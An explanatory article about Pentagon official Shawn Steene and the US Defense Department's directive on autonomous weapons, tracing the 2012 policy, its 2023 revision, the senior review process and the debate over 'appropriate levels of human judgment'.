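# Shawn Steene and the 2023 Revision of the Pentagon's Directive on Autonomous Weapons

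## Steene's job and the 2012 directive

Shawn Steene is a career civil servant at the Pentagon who worked for years on the US military's policy on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input once switched on. That policy is Department of Defense (DoD) Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems". DoD issued it in November 2012 and replaced it with a revised version in January 2023. Steene explained the 2012 version on podcasts and in recorded talks, and he represented the United States at United Nations meetings on these weapons.

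Steene's account matters because he works for the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, who oversees the whole subject under the directive, helps decide whether the most autonomous weapons may go ahead, and approves DoD's position on selling such weapons abroad. His explanations of the directive's wording therefore come from the office in charge of it. Where his podcast remarks differ from the signed policy, the policy governs.

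### Career and part in the revision

According to his undated author profile at Articles of War, a law-of-war site run from West Point, Steene has worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense since 2000, on both regional and functional portfolios. Before autonomy, he worked on space policy, according to the show notes for *The Policy and Law of Lethal Autonomy* (2021), an episode of the US Army podcast The Convergence. His work covered launch, satellite control, orbital debris, spacecraft manoeuvring close to one another, and strategic stability, and he handled all of the office's space-related directives and instructions.

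By July 2018 Steene had moved to weapons. On a podcast that month, the research organisation CNA (2018) introduced him as the person who "manages" Directive 3000.09 and as a member of the US delegation to the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons. No public document explains what managing the directive involved. In its list of participants for the following year's sessions in Geneva, the United Nations (2019) listed him as Senior Force Planner and one of two alternate heads of the delegation, under a State Department lawyer.

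In February 2021, The Convergence gave Steene's title as Senior Force Developer for Emerging Technologies, covering autonomous weapons and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. An undated Naval Postgraduate School notice of a recorded talk uses the same title. His latest dated title is from November 2023, when the author note to *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) listed him as Senior Policy Advisor for Autonomous Weapons Policy and Directed-Energy Weapons Policy. His Articles of War profile uses "senior policy advisor for emerging capabilities", which may be a later title or just a shorter version of that one. No public source found shows what post he holds in December 2026.

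No source found identifies Steene as the leader of the 2023 revision, and the sources that name a leader name someone else. Inside Defense, a trade publication, reported that Michael Horowitz, then director of the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, was leading the update. Horowitz also presented the new text to reporters, according to Breaking Defense (2023). In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) wrote that "the office I worked in" had rewritten the directive.

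Steene may well have worked in that office or next to it. In an interview with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published as *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024), Horowitz said the office covered AI and autonomy, directed energy, biotechnology and hypersonics, and later merged with the force development office. Those subjects and office names fit Steene's titles closely, but this is an inference from job titles and doesn't show who wrote which paragraph. In his own article from November 2023, Steene discloses that he helped develop the Political Declaration, a non-binding US-led statement on military AI, and cites the directive's senior reviews as an example of good practice, but he doesn't claim any part in rewriting the directive. It is safe to say only that he managed the 2012 directive, at least in 2018, and that any role he had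 in the revision is not on the public record.

### What a DoD directive is

A DoD directive is an internal order that sets policy for the department and assigns jobs to named offices. The Deputy Secretary of Defense, the department's second-ranking official, approves it. Ashton Carter signed the 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, and Kathleen Hicks approved its revision, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

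The directive binds all of DoD, including the armed services, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands that run operations, and the defence agencies, but no one outside it. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that neither version covers the Central Intelligence Agency, which has taken an active part in US drone strikes, and that the United States has no government-wide policy on autonomous weapons for policing or border control. The directive affects arms manufacturers only indirectly, through what DoD is willing to buy.

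Congress did not pass Directive 3000.09 as a statute, so an administration can rewrite it. Horowitz noted in May 2025 that the Trump administration could revise or replace it. DoD must review each of its directives every ten years and then cancel, extend or revise it. Some of the duties in Directive 3000.09 would still apply if it were cancelled, because they restate obligations that exist elsewhere. For example, a weapon that US forces could not use in compliance with the law of war would fail its legal review with or without the directive.

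The directive is also not a ban, though many people have read it as one. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs members of Congress, wrote in March 2026 that, contrary to a number of news reports, US policy did not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons. (The same briefing notes that since September 2025 the department has also gone by the name Department of War.)

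### Three kinds of weapon

DoD classifies weapons by whether a human or the weapon selects the target. The directive's glossary defines selecting as determining that a particular target or a specific group of targets is to be engaged.

A **semi-autonomous weapon system** is intended, once activated, to engage only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. For example, a fighter pilot firing an AIM-120, a radar-guided missile, chooses an enemy aircraft and fires, and the missile steers itself to it. A semi-autonomous system may find and track possible targets, bring them to the operator's attention, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and home in, but a person must choose the target.

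Once activated, an **autonomous weapon system** can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Horowitz gives the example of a hypothetical next-generation missile. A commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches the missile. Its seeker turns on only after launch. It then searches for a target with a computer-vision algorithm and steers towards whatever it identifies, and nobody can overrule it.

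An **operator-supervised autonomous weapon system** is an autonomous weapon whose operators can step in and stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that the US Navy has deployed on ships since 1980, is one when it is in automatic mode. A sailor normally controls it directly, but if more missiles are coming in than a person can track, the operator can switch it to automatic and let it engage them itself. By DoD's definition, then, the Navy had an autonomous weapon at sea three decades before the 2012 directive. In that directive, this class is called "human-supervised". Scharre (2023) notes the change of name in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, a commentary on the revised text.

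The line between the first two classes is less clear than the definitions suggest. Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch. DoD counts these as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximize the likelihood that, when the seeker turns on, the only targets in its view are ones the operator has selected. A missile's class therefore depends partly on how people fire it, and the same missile fired into crowded airspace might not qualify as semi-autonomous. Horowitz compares the imagined missile with an AIM-120 and says the difference is that the seeker is now smarter. The argument over where to draw these lines continues. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) called for an update to the definitions in July 2026.

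### What the 2012 text required

Paul Scharre, now at the Center for a New American Security, led the DoD working group that drafted the original directive. Horowitz calls it the world's first policy on autonomous weapon systems. When the Federation of American Scientists reported the new policy, it noted that the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had urged DoD a few months earlier to use autonomy more aggressively in military missions.

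The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) stated that its aim was to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". Such failures can result from coding errors, malfunctions, operator confusion, severed data links, enemy hacking, jamming, decoys, or unforeseen battlefield situations. An unintended engagement is any use of force that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to target. This includes cases where a weapon hits the right target but causes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

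The policy applied to vehicles and guided munitions, and to both lethal and non-lethal force. It excluded cyber operations, unarmed drones, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and mines. Every weapon it covered, including semi-autonomous ones, had to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This standard does not require a person to approve each shot.

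The directive also required the services to show through testing that every weapon within its scope worked as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. A weapon had to finish an engagement within the time its commander intended, or else break off or seek more input from an operator. It also had to be robust enough to minimize failures and takeovers by outsiders. Testers were to look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behavior that appears only when a complex system operates in a complex environment. Trained operators needed an interface they could readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear steps for turning functions on and off.

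The 2012 directive required more tests if a system changed after its first round of operational testing. The first was a regression test, which checks whether new software has broken something that used to work. Testers also had to identify any new operating state and any change in how the system moves from one state to another, for example from tracking to firing. Each new or revised state needed its own testing, and a change in the transitions could require another round of operational testing for the whole weapon.

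On top of this came senior review, an extra approval for the weapons that worried the drafters most. The 2012 text approached it from the other end, by listing the uses that could go through the ordinary acquisition process:

- Semi-autonomous weapons. If one was on an unmanned platform and lost its communications, it must not go on to select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected.
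- Supervised autonomous weapons defending a manned base, or a manned ship or vehicle from on board, against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. They could not select humans as targets.
- Autonomous weapons using non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of electronic jamming, against equipment.

Anything else needed approval before formal development and again before fielding from the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition, Technology, and Logistics, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking officer. A Phalanx on a crewed destroyer was exempt, but Horowitz's imagined missile and a supervised defensive gun on an uncrewed vessel would not have been. Exemption depended on intended use, so a commander could not use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that fell outside the list without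 approval.

The first approval had five requirements. The system had to be designed to allow appropriate human judgment, complete engagements in the intended time or stop, and guard against failure and loss of control. There had to be a plan for realistic testing, and lawyers had to have done a preliminary review. The second approval had six requirements, most of them for results rather than plans: demonstrated human judgment, working safeguards, test data from realistic conditions, adequate training, a usable interface and a completed legal review. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* counts these as 11 additional requirements.

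In cases of urgent military operational need, the three officials could ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the requirements, except for the legal review.

The procedure also had practical gaps. According to Scharre, nothing in the acquisition process required programme staff to check whether their weapon needed senior review, and the 2012 text did not make clear whom they should approach to start one. An amendment of 8 May 2017 fixed neither problem. DoD described it as administrative, and it updated office titles and references to other documents. For instance, the rule on non-lethal weapons had cited Directive 3000.3 and now cited its successor, 3000.03E.

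For most of the directive's first decade, and possibly all of it, nobody used the senior review. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it, which could mean that no programme had met the criteria or that some programme had received a waiver. Horowitz later confirmed, in FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*, that no part of DoD had yet triggered the full process. CSIS took the fact that nobody had attempted the review as proof of how demanding it was. Given Scharre's point about the missing step in acquisition, it is also possible that the people running some programmes never asked whether they needed a review. Either way, outsiders had no past decisions to show how DoD would apply the directive, so they had to rely on its text and on what officials like Steene told them about it.

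## What Steene said before the revision, 2018 to 2021

Steene explained the 2012 directive to outside audiences at least four times between July 2018 and February 2021, on two podcasts, in an Army webinar and in a recorded talk. The podcasts' show notes summarise what the guests discussed, and the web pages for the other two events give little more than titles, dates and speakers. These sources show the message Steene helped to deliver, but they do not quote Steene.

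### The four talks

CNA released the earliest of them, *Terminator or Data?*, on 20 July 2018 as an episode of its podcast AI with AI. Larry Lewis, who ran CNA's centre for autonomy and AI and worked on reducing civilian casualties, interviewed Steene. According to the episode notes, they discussed what the directive "actually means" and some common misconceptions about military AI, including how these surface in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. The notes don't list the misconceptions. The title comes from the suggestion that future AI may look more like Data, the benign android in Star Trek, than like Skynet, the computer system that attacks humanity in the Terminator films.

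The webinar was about ethics and policy frameworks for autonomy on the battlefield. Steene spoke alongside Philip Root and Alka Patel, who worked at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Mad Scientist, the US Army programme on future warfare that also produces The Convergence, dates the event to 9 January 2021, but that is probably a mistake for 9 February. The organisers posted the speakers' biographies on 1 February, notes on 9 February and the video on 10 February, and they had posted their previous webinar's video within a day of the event.

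The most detailed account is the 18 February 2021 episode of the podcast The Convergence, an interview with Steene and Michael Meier, the Army lawyer who reviews every proposed new Army weapon for compliance with international law. The episode notes list six points without attributing any to one guest, so they are the host's summary of what both men said.

The main point is that neither existing law nor DoD policy specifically bans or restricts autonomous weapons, although the weapons must comply with the law of armed conflict and DoD directives. Operators and their supervisors remain responsible, and the directive provides for case-by-case reviews. "Restrict" is a poor word here, since the law and directives do restrict these weapons, and the host calls the law and directives restrictions two sentences later.

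The host also reported that DoD had deliberately kept its directives from being "threat informed", to avoid a "race to the bottom". This seems to mean that the American standard would not drop if a rival fielded weapons with less human oversight. However, the host said that the meaning of "appropriate level of human judgement" can shift as machines improve, while the ethical principles behind it stay the same.

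Steene also said that DoD currently preferred semi-autonomous weapons, and that lethal autonomous ones would at first have to perform far above a "better than human" standard to be trusted. He thought that standard might fall as people, especially younger ones, grew used to the weapons. The directive requires realistic testing but no comparison with human performance, so the standard he described was probably a forecast of what the military would accept.

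Steene recorded the last of the four talks for a Naval Postgraduate School meeting on the policy and ethics of intelligent autonomous systems. Mortimore (2021) announced the recording in a blog post, *SLAMR 2.0 Autonomous Weapons Systems Policy*, writing that Steene had made it "earlier today" and that the video and slides were already available. The school's library dates the post to 27 February, a Saturday, so Steene may have made the recording the day before. The meeting took place the following week, and the school listed Lewis, Patel and Robert Work, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense, among the other speakers.

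### The mistaken belief in a compulsory "human in the loop"

The same month, Colonel Marc Pelini told reporters something quite different. Pelini headed capabilities and requirements at the Pentagon's joint office for countering small unmanned aircraft, and was discussing drone swarms that might attack faster than one person could respond. ASDNews' *DOD Official Discusses Unmanned Aircraft Systems, Human Decision-Making, AI* (2021), a repost of a DoD news story of 3 February, quotes Pelini as saying that "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop". Pelini gave existing DoD policy as the reason.

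Gregory Allen wrote in the 2022 CSIS commentary that Pelini was "simply wrong." Allen pointed out that neither the directive nor any other DoD policy contained the requirement, and he found it remarkable that an officer developing counter-drone technology believed otherwise. The problem Pelini described is very close to the defensive use that the 2012 directive exempted from senior review.

Allen's other example was General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command. In April 2021 Murray said that a human had to be involved in any decision to use lethal force against another human, and he thought this was "well within our current policies". Murray was somewhat closer to the directive's text than Pelini, because its exemption from senior review for defensive weapons did not cover weapons that select humans as targets. Those weapons needed senior review, but the directive did not require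 a person to approve each shot.

Part of the trouble is the word "loop". Pelini also said that a human must be in the decision cycle "at some point" to authorise the engagement. If switching a gun to automatic counts as authorising what it then shoots at, the directive does expect that much. If each shot needs its own approval, it doesn't. Horowitz draws the same distinction between an operational loop, in which a person always approves the mission and answers for the use of force, and a tactical loop around the individual shot, which many existing weapons lack. Horowitz would drop the phrase altogether for autonomous weapons and talk about human judgment. (Nuclear weapons are an exception: the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for decisions on their use.)

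Horowitz says people misread the 2012 directive in opposite ways. Advocacy groups outside the Pentagon seemed to think the Pentagon was "stockpiling killer robots in the basement", while many people inside thought that policy prohibited autonomous weapons. Some also believed that the directive limited research, prototyping and experiments, which it does not. Horowitz argues that these beliefs hold back development, because programme staff avoid autonomy for fear of rules that don't exist. Horowitz's office rewrote the directive, so he has a stake in showing that the text is not the obstacle. Still, Pelini's and Murray's statements are independent evidence that senior people misunderstood it, and Horowitz wrote in 2025 that the revision had not ended the confusion.

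### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

The directive doesn't require a person to approve each shot. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies*, a US paper for the UN expert group in Geneva dated 28 August 2018, gives the fullest official explanation from these years of what the directive requires instead. Steene belonged to the US delegation that summer, but the paper lists no individual author, so it is evidence of the American position and not of his own views.

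The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The right amount of human judgment can differ between weapons, between war at sea and on land, between operations, and between functions of the same weapon. Sometimes less human involvement is better. The paper's examples are the Phalanx gun, the Navy's Aegis combat system and the Patriot air defence system, which can strike incoming projectiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner.

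"Judgment" is different from control over the weapon. An operator may control every function of a weapon and still exercise almost no judgment, for example by reflexively pressing a button to approve whatever strike the machine recommends. Automating routine tasks can also give the operator more time to understand the situation. The paper describes an Air Force system that serves the pilot's intentions by taking control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, then handing it back.

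The people who exercise this judgment do so at several stages, many of them long before anyone fires. Take a destroyer facing more incoming missiles than its crew can track:

- Engineers have decided which sensor readings the defensive gun will treat as an incoming threat. They have also built the interface the crew will use.
- Testers have tried the gun in realistic conditions, and lawyers have reviewed it. Because it defends a crewed ship, it needs no senior review.
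- The Navy has trained the crew and written procedures for using the automatic mode.
- The commander authorises the gun's use to protect the ship, taking into account any civilian aircraft and vessels nearby.
- An operator switches it to automatic. The gun then picks out and fires at individual missiles while the operator watches, ready to stop it.

People decide what kind of target the gun may hit, where and for how long, but not which missile it hits first. *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) argues that this is lawful even if the operator had no specific target in mind when activating the weapon. The weapon must be reliable enough to direct force only at lawful targets, such as incoming projectiles. The expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage, and commanders must take feasible precautions, which may include warning mariners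 and civilian air traffic, monitoring the weapon, or using rounds that destroy themselves in flight.

So people make the law-of-war assessment, and the machine doesn't have to. The 2018 paper gives the example of an autonomous weapon confined to an enemy headquarters complex. The whole area is a military objective, so commanders could use the weapon there much as they would use artillery. Another weapon might look for a radio signal that only enemy radars emit. The Convergence's notes blur this point. According to them, the autonomous systems themselves must be able to distinguish targets from non-combatants and keep attacks proportionate. The US papers put those duties on the commander, who has to know how the weapon will behave in a particular setting.

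If the two sides agree a ceasefire after a commander has launched a weapon but before it strikes, the United States classes the strike as an "unintended engagement", even if the target was originally authorised. This is one reason the directive requires a weapon to finish within the time its commander intended.

### Is the standard too vague?

A standard that varies with the weapon, the setting and the state of technology may not constrain anyone. The directive sets no minimum time for a decision, no minimum amount of information and no limit on how long a weapon may search on its own. An official who wants a weapon can call almost any arrangement appropriate. Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, counts nearly two dozen uses of "appropriate" in the short directive and complains that commanders still can't tell from it what they must do before using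 such a weapon.

The objection is partly right. The standard does rule out some cases, such as the button-pressing operator in the 2018 paper or a commander who launches a weapon without knowing what it will attack. The directive's separate requirements for testing, training and interfaces are also more concrete than the phrase. But in harder cases, the phrase's meaning depends on what reviewers decide, and before the revision there were no decisions from the senior reviewers to go by. Human Rights Watch has since urged DoD to make its reviews transparent.

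CNAS (2016), the think tank where Scharre works, published a statement that is more specific but doesn't require a person to approve every shot. It proposes that people must have enough information about the weapon, the targets and the context, and enough time, to make an informed decision that the attacks are lawful. They must also be able to decide when attacks should stop. This would not require real-time supervision, which many existing weapons, such as cruise missiles, also lack.

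The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) wanted a tighter standard and urged governments to define lethal autonomous weapons as those that operate without "meaningful human control" when identifying, selecting and applying force to targets. In *Ethics and Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2018), the International Committee of the Red Cross argued that humans must keep control over weapons and the use of force, both to comply with the law and for ethical reasons, and called on states to urgently set limits on autonomy.

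The case for close control is strongest when the targets are people. Deveraux quotes the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argues that telling a legitimate target from an illegitimate one depends on context, often political context, which programmers will find extremely difficult to capture. A soldier may be surrendering, or too badly wounded to fight. An engineer or a commander can't settle such questions hours ahead, because the answer may change just before the weapon fires. These questions hardly arise for a gun that shoots at missiles, and Sparrow accepts that they matter less in forms of warfare where surrender is rare or easy to recognise.

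In 2018 the United States objected to a standard of human control, arguing that countries interpret the term differently and that new technology could soon make any agreed standard obsolete. Controls also vary so much between weapons, it said, that a lesson from one may not apply to another. It argued that the law of war aims to protect civilians and has never treated control as an end in itself. It added that autonomy can give people more control over the effects of force, as when a Hellfire or Javelin missile homes in on a target that an operator has chosen. Horowitz adds that "meaningful human control" implies a level of supervision that many existing guided weapons do not meet, let alone unguided ones.

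The complaint about divergent interpretations applies just as well to "appropriate", and according to Deveraux, delegates in Geneva have criticised both terms as "too vague, subjective and unclear". The Hellfire and Javelin examples are convincing, but they involve targets that a human has already picked out. They are little help in judging a weapon that searches a wide area for targets its operator doesn't know about, which is the case that worries campaigners. However, if "control" requires constant supervision of the weapon, it would rule out long-accepted weapons without obviously protecting anyone.

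Patriot is an awkward example for the American side. The 2018 paper cites it as a system in which less human involvement can be appropriate, but later mentions that Patriots have accidentally shot down friendly aircraft. The paper concludes that operator error often causes failures and that better training could prevent them. But training only helps if the operator has time to use it. Deveraux warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output because one assumes it is right, and quotes the analysts Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen, who argue that many systems work too fast for anyone to challenge them. A sailor who has a stop button but only a few seconds to use it may add little protection. This is a problem both for anyone who relies on last-minute human control and for a government that cites supervision as reassurance.

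The two sides also disagree about accountability. The United States argued in 2018 that autonomous weapons create no accountability gap, because machines are not moral agents and people remain responsible for their decisions to use force. But in its 2020 commentaries it added that unintended harm to civilians from an accident or malfunction does not in itself violate the law of war, and that a decision must be judged on the information available at the time. A commander could therefore be responsible for launching a weapon that killed civilians without violating the law of war. The same is true of a bomb with a faulty fuse, but this matters more if autonomous weapons fail in ways that are harder for commanders to foresee.

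### Deveraux's attempt at a definition

Robert Work had already tried to connect the standard more closely to decisions in combat. In April 2021, CNAS published seven principles intended to build on the directive. As Deveraux quotes them, the use of an autonomous weapon meets the standard if it follows directly from a person's deliberate choice to make a lawful attack.

Deveraux goes further and asks DoD to write down what must happen before a commander may activate such a weapon. The monograph groups the requirements under certification, authority, restrictions and accountability. Operators would qualify through courses and simulated missions, with a formal Army skill code. Orders would specify which level of command could release each weapon, perhaps a division or joint task force for one sent deep into enemy territory and a brigade or battalion for less controversial ones. Planners would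 work through a checklist covering flight paths, engagement areas, permitted targets and how long the weapon may operate without human contact. Units would have to report and investigate anything that went wrong, possibly adding it to a database like the one DoD keeps for aviation accidents. A lawful attack planned by a trained and certified staff would then count as an exercise of appropriate judgment.

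This would give commanders something to check and investigators something to review afterwards. It would not settle the argument with campaigners, because it puts nearly all the judgment before launch and then lets the weapon choose targets alone. A checklist also doesn't ensure that its entries are good. In one of Deveraux's scenarios, armed drones watch an enemy supply road, and their settings might let them attack whenever three or more vehicles appear. An aid convoy or a line of fleeing families could meet that condition. Whether a certified staff would catch the problem depends on what it knew about the traffic on that road and whether anyone had the time and authority to reject the setting.

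## The January 2023 revision and how senior review works

Steene appears to have given no public talk or interview about the 2023 text. The published reasons for the revision come from Horowitz and DoD's news service.

### Why DoD rewrote the directive

The revision's timing was set by the ten-year limit on DoD directives, which the 2012 text reached in November 2022. In January 2023, Horowitz told reporters that "the timelines of DoD bureaucracy" had driven the release. According to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023), he also played down the changes as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements".

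DoD could have extended the old text, so the deadline doesn't explain the new content. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), an official news story, gave three reasons for the changes: advances in technology, changes in DoD's structure and changes in the security environment.

One reason for the revision was that DoD itself had changed. In 2018 it split the job of one of the three approving officials, the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition, Technology, and Logistics, into two. It also adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 and created a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in 2022, and the old text mentioned neither. On security, Horowitz pointed to Ukraine, where both sides jam the radio links that pilots use to fly drones, making a drone useless unless it can continue by itself.

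Horowitz told CSIS in 2024 that the revision was "mostly a good governance move", meant to make clear what DoD policy did and did not allow. Human Rights Watch had called the 2012 directive the world's first moratorium on fully autonomous weapons, which *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (Kahn, 2023) gives as an example of the confusion outside DoD.

### What changed and what stayed the same

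The revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 but kept its core. Both versions use the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Scharre notes that changing this phrase would have been very significant, because the United States has built its position at the UN talks around it. The 2023 text still banned no type of weapon and kept the two-stage review.

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
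|---|---|---|
| Approval before development | Under Secretaries for Policy and for Acquisition, Technology, and Logistics; Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under Secretaries for Policy and for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| Approval before fielding | The same three officials | Under Secretaries for Policy and for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman |
| Exempt supervised defences | Those protecting crewed bases, ships and vehicles | Also remote weapons linked by a network, and weapons protecting uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
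| Changes to an approved weapon | No rule on repeating the review | New review if the changes are substantial |
| AI | Not mentioned | Must follow DoD's AI ethical principles and its responsible AI strategy |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other conditions |
| Help for programme staff | None | Working group and flow chart |
| Waiver | Three officials ask together; legal review still required | Any one of four officials may ask; no exception for legal review |

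Scharre considers the new glossary entry for "specific target group" the most significant clarification. The 2012 text never defined the phrase, although its definition of semi-autonomous weapons depended on it. Under the 2023 definition, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. A missile sent against one column of tanks that an operator has selected is therefore semi-autonomous, while a missile sent to find and destroy any tank of a given model is autonomous, even if an operator chose the model.

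By contrast, replacing "human operator" with "operator" made no difference. Both versions define an operator as a person.

Human Rights Watch objected to several other wording changes. The 2012 directive required testing and training to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, whereas the new one requires "sufficient confidence". Scharre agrees that this is a softer requirement. The new phrase is more realistic, because no amount of testing can guarantee how a complex weapon will behave in combat, but it leaves officials to decide how much confidence is enough. The 2023 directive gave the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering the job of overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, which could settle that question if DoD makes them strict.

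The group also feared that a new definition of "unintended engagement" would leave out accidental harm. The revision had changed the wording from force "resulting in damage to" unintended targets to force "against" them. A weapon that hit the right target but wrecked a nearby water plant might not count as an unintended engagement under the new wording. At a briefing for campaigners on 30 January 2023, an unnamed DoD official replied that the aim was to broaden the definition. The worry seems overstated, since both versions expressly include unacceptable collateral damage.

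Human Rights Watch was right that DoD had removed several references to "control", a word the United States has long resisted in Geneva. The official said that DoD had deleted one phrase, about losing control of a weapon to unauthorised parties, for technical accuracy, and that the word had raised questions about how control differs from judgment. The revised directive still required designers to guard against outsiders interfering with the weapon.

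### How a weapon gets approved

Under the 2023 text, a weapon that needed senior review had to pass it twice. (According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum ordered DoD in June 2026 to update the directive, so the details may have changed.)

The first approval comes before formal development. For a major programme this means Milestone B, when a weapon leaves the technology stage and becomes a formal acquisition programme. For smaller programmes it comes after the preliminary design review. Laboratory work, prototypes and field experiments need no senior approval.

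The service that wants the weapon sends its request to the Under Secretary for Policy. The three approving officials must then verify seven things. Five carry over from the 2012 directive: appropriate human judgment, limits on the attack, safeguards against failure, test plans and a preliminary legal review. The revision tightened the first two, so reviewers now judge the design against how the military plans to use the weapon, and the limits cover area and other conditions as well as time.

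The other two points were new. The weapon's design and the plan for using it must account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. If the weapon uses AI, there must be plans to follow DoD's AI principles and strategy.

The second approval comes before fielding and also has seven points. As in 2012, most of them concern results rather than plans, but the revision added to them. Tests must now have shown that programmers can change the software quickly enough to correct unwanted behaviour. There must also be a system for spotting changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use that could cause failures later, and any use of AI must follow DoD's principles and strategy. Fielding covers any operational use, so a service needs this approval even to use a prototype in combat.

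Horowitz has described the process both as "a huge bureaucratic lift" and, in a 2025 article, as "a simple checklist". These descriptions are compatible because most of the criteria are things DoD already expects of any weapon, but getting two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman to sign, twice, is a lot of work. Horowitz expects some weapons to pass review much more easily than others. It is easier to show that an algorithm can accurately recognise enemy ships or aircraft than that it can tell whether a person is a combatant. An autonomous tank would be especially hard to test because it could encounter so many different situations.

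The Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group supports the three officials but makes no decisions. Its members come from those officials' offices, from DoD's lawyers, AI office and operational testers, and from several parts of the Joint Staff. All must be federal employees or serving members of the military. A military service can also ask the group whether a weapon needs review and what problems the reviewers are likely to raise.

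The revision also addressed the risk that nobody would ask whether a weapon needed senior review. The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment had to make programmes record why an exempt weapon did not need it, once before development and again before fielding. Scharre compares this to adding a box to tick on the acquisition paperwork. However, the directive did not name anyone outside the programme to check these explanations.

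### Two invented examples

Under the flow chart, a weapon that fits any of the exemptions in paragraph 1.2.d, or falls within an earlier approval, goes through ordinary acquisition. Any other weapon needs senior review. The two weapons below are hypothetical examples.

The Army wants a small explosive drone that would need senior review. It would circle over a ten-kilometre square for up to 40 minutes and dive on any rocket launcher of a certain model. It would have no radio link after launch.

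1. Nobody has approved it or anything like it before. It isn't semi-autonomous either, because a model of launcher is not a specific target group.
2. It doesn't defend a base, ship or vehicle with people in it, and no operator supervises it.
3. It doesn't defend an uncrewed vehicle or vessel.
4. It uses explosives, so the exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force doesn't apply.

The drone therefore needs both approvals. Before development, the reviewers would want to know what it does when its 40 minutes run out, and how the design handles a launcher parked beside a hospital. Before fielding, they would want test results, including some from tests with decoys and civilian lorries that look like launchers.

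Suppose the Army then wants to add tanks to the target list or use the drone in cities. A substantial change in targets, surroundings, mission, algorithms or expected enemy countermeasures requires a new review if it takes the weapon outside the original approval. Scharre calls this rule particularly consequential. It matters most for AI weapons, because their developers may retrain them often and the directive requires tests to confirm that their algorithms can be reprogrammed quickly on new data. A small software update would probably not need a new review, but the directive doesn't define "substantially". The rule would give a service a reason to ask for broad approval the first time.

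The Navy wants to put an automatic gun on an uncrewed supply boat to shoot down attacking drones, and the gun is exempt from senior review. An operator on a ship 30 kilometres away watches through a data link and can stop it from firing.

A gun that defends an uncrewed Navy boat is autonomous if it selects its own targets. The exemption from senior review for weapons defending crewed vessels doesn't cover it, but the exemption that DoD added in 2023 does if the gun is supervised and fires only at equipment. The Navy still has to test the gun, obtain a legal review and record why it is exempt. The gun would have needed senior approval under the 2012 text, and it would still need it under the 2023 text if the Navy wanted it to fire at people trying to board.

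### How far the exemptions and the waiver reach

The supply boat example shows how much depends on the word "defending". Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word was "doing a ton of work", because in enemy territory almost any weapon could count as defending the vehicle that carries it. He gave the example of a robot dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous cannon. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them without senior approval as long as it did not target humans, even though tanks usually have people inside.

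Scharre also points out that, oddly, the 2023 text exempted weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles more broadly than weapons that protect crewed bases and ships. Only those protecting crewed bases and ships had to be for local defence against attacks that were urgent or too numerous to handle.

The new exemptions also allow the supervisor to be far away. Scharre notes that people next to a malfunctioning gun can shut it down by hand, and that the revision no longer requires this safeguard for an exemption. Breaking Defense reads the text as letting the weapon keep firing if the network fails and no one is on site. Continued firing could save lives if an enemy jams the network before a missile attack, but it could also kill people if the weapon malfunctions, as Patriot launchers did in 2003.

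That reading is doubtful. A gun designed to keep firing after its only supervisor loses contact would arguably no longer count as operator-supervised, and so would lose its exemption. But DoD did not spell this out, and it also dropped the 2012 rule on semi-autonomous weapons that lose communications. The rule may have seemed redundant, since any weapon with a deliberate autonomous mode still needed review unless another exemption applied, but keeping it would have been safer.

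The Deputy Secretary's waiver for urgent military need is a wider exception, because it can remove the senior review altogether. Scharre notes that replacing "and" with "or" in the list of officials who may request the waiver meant that any one of them could ask for it, even if the others disagreed.

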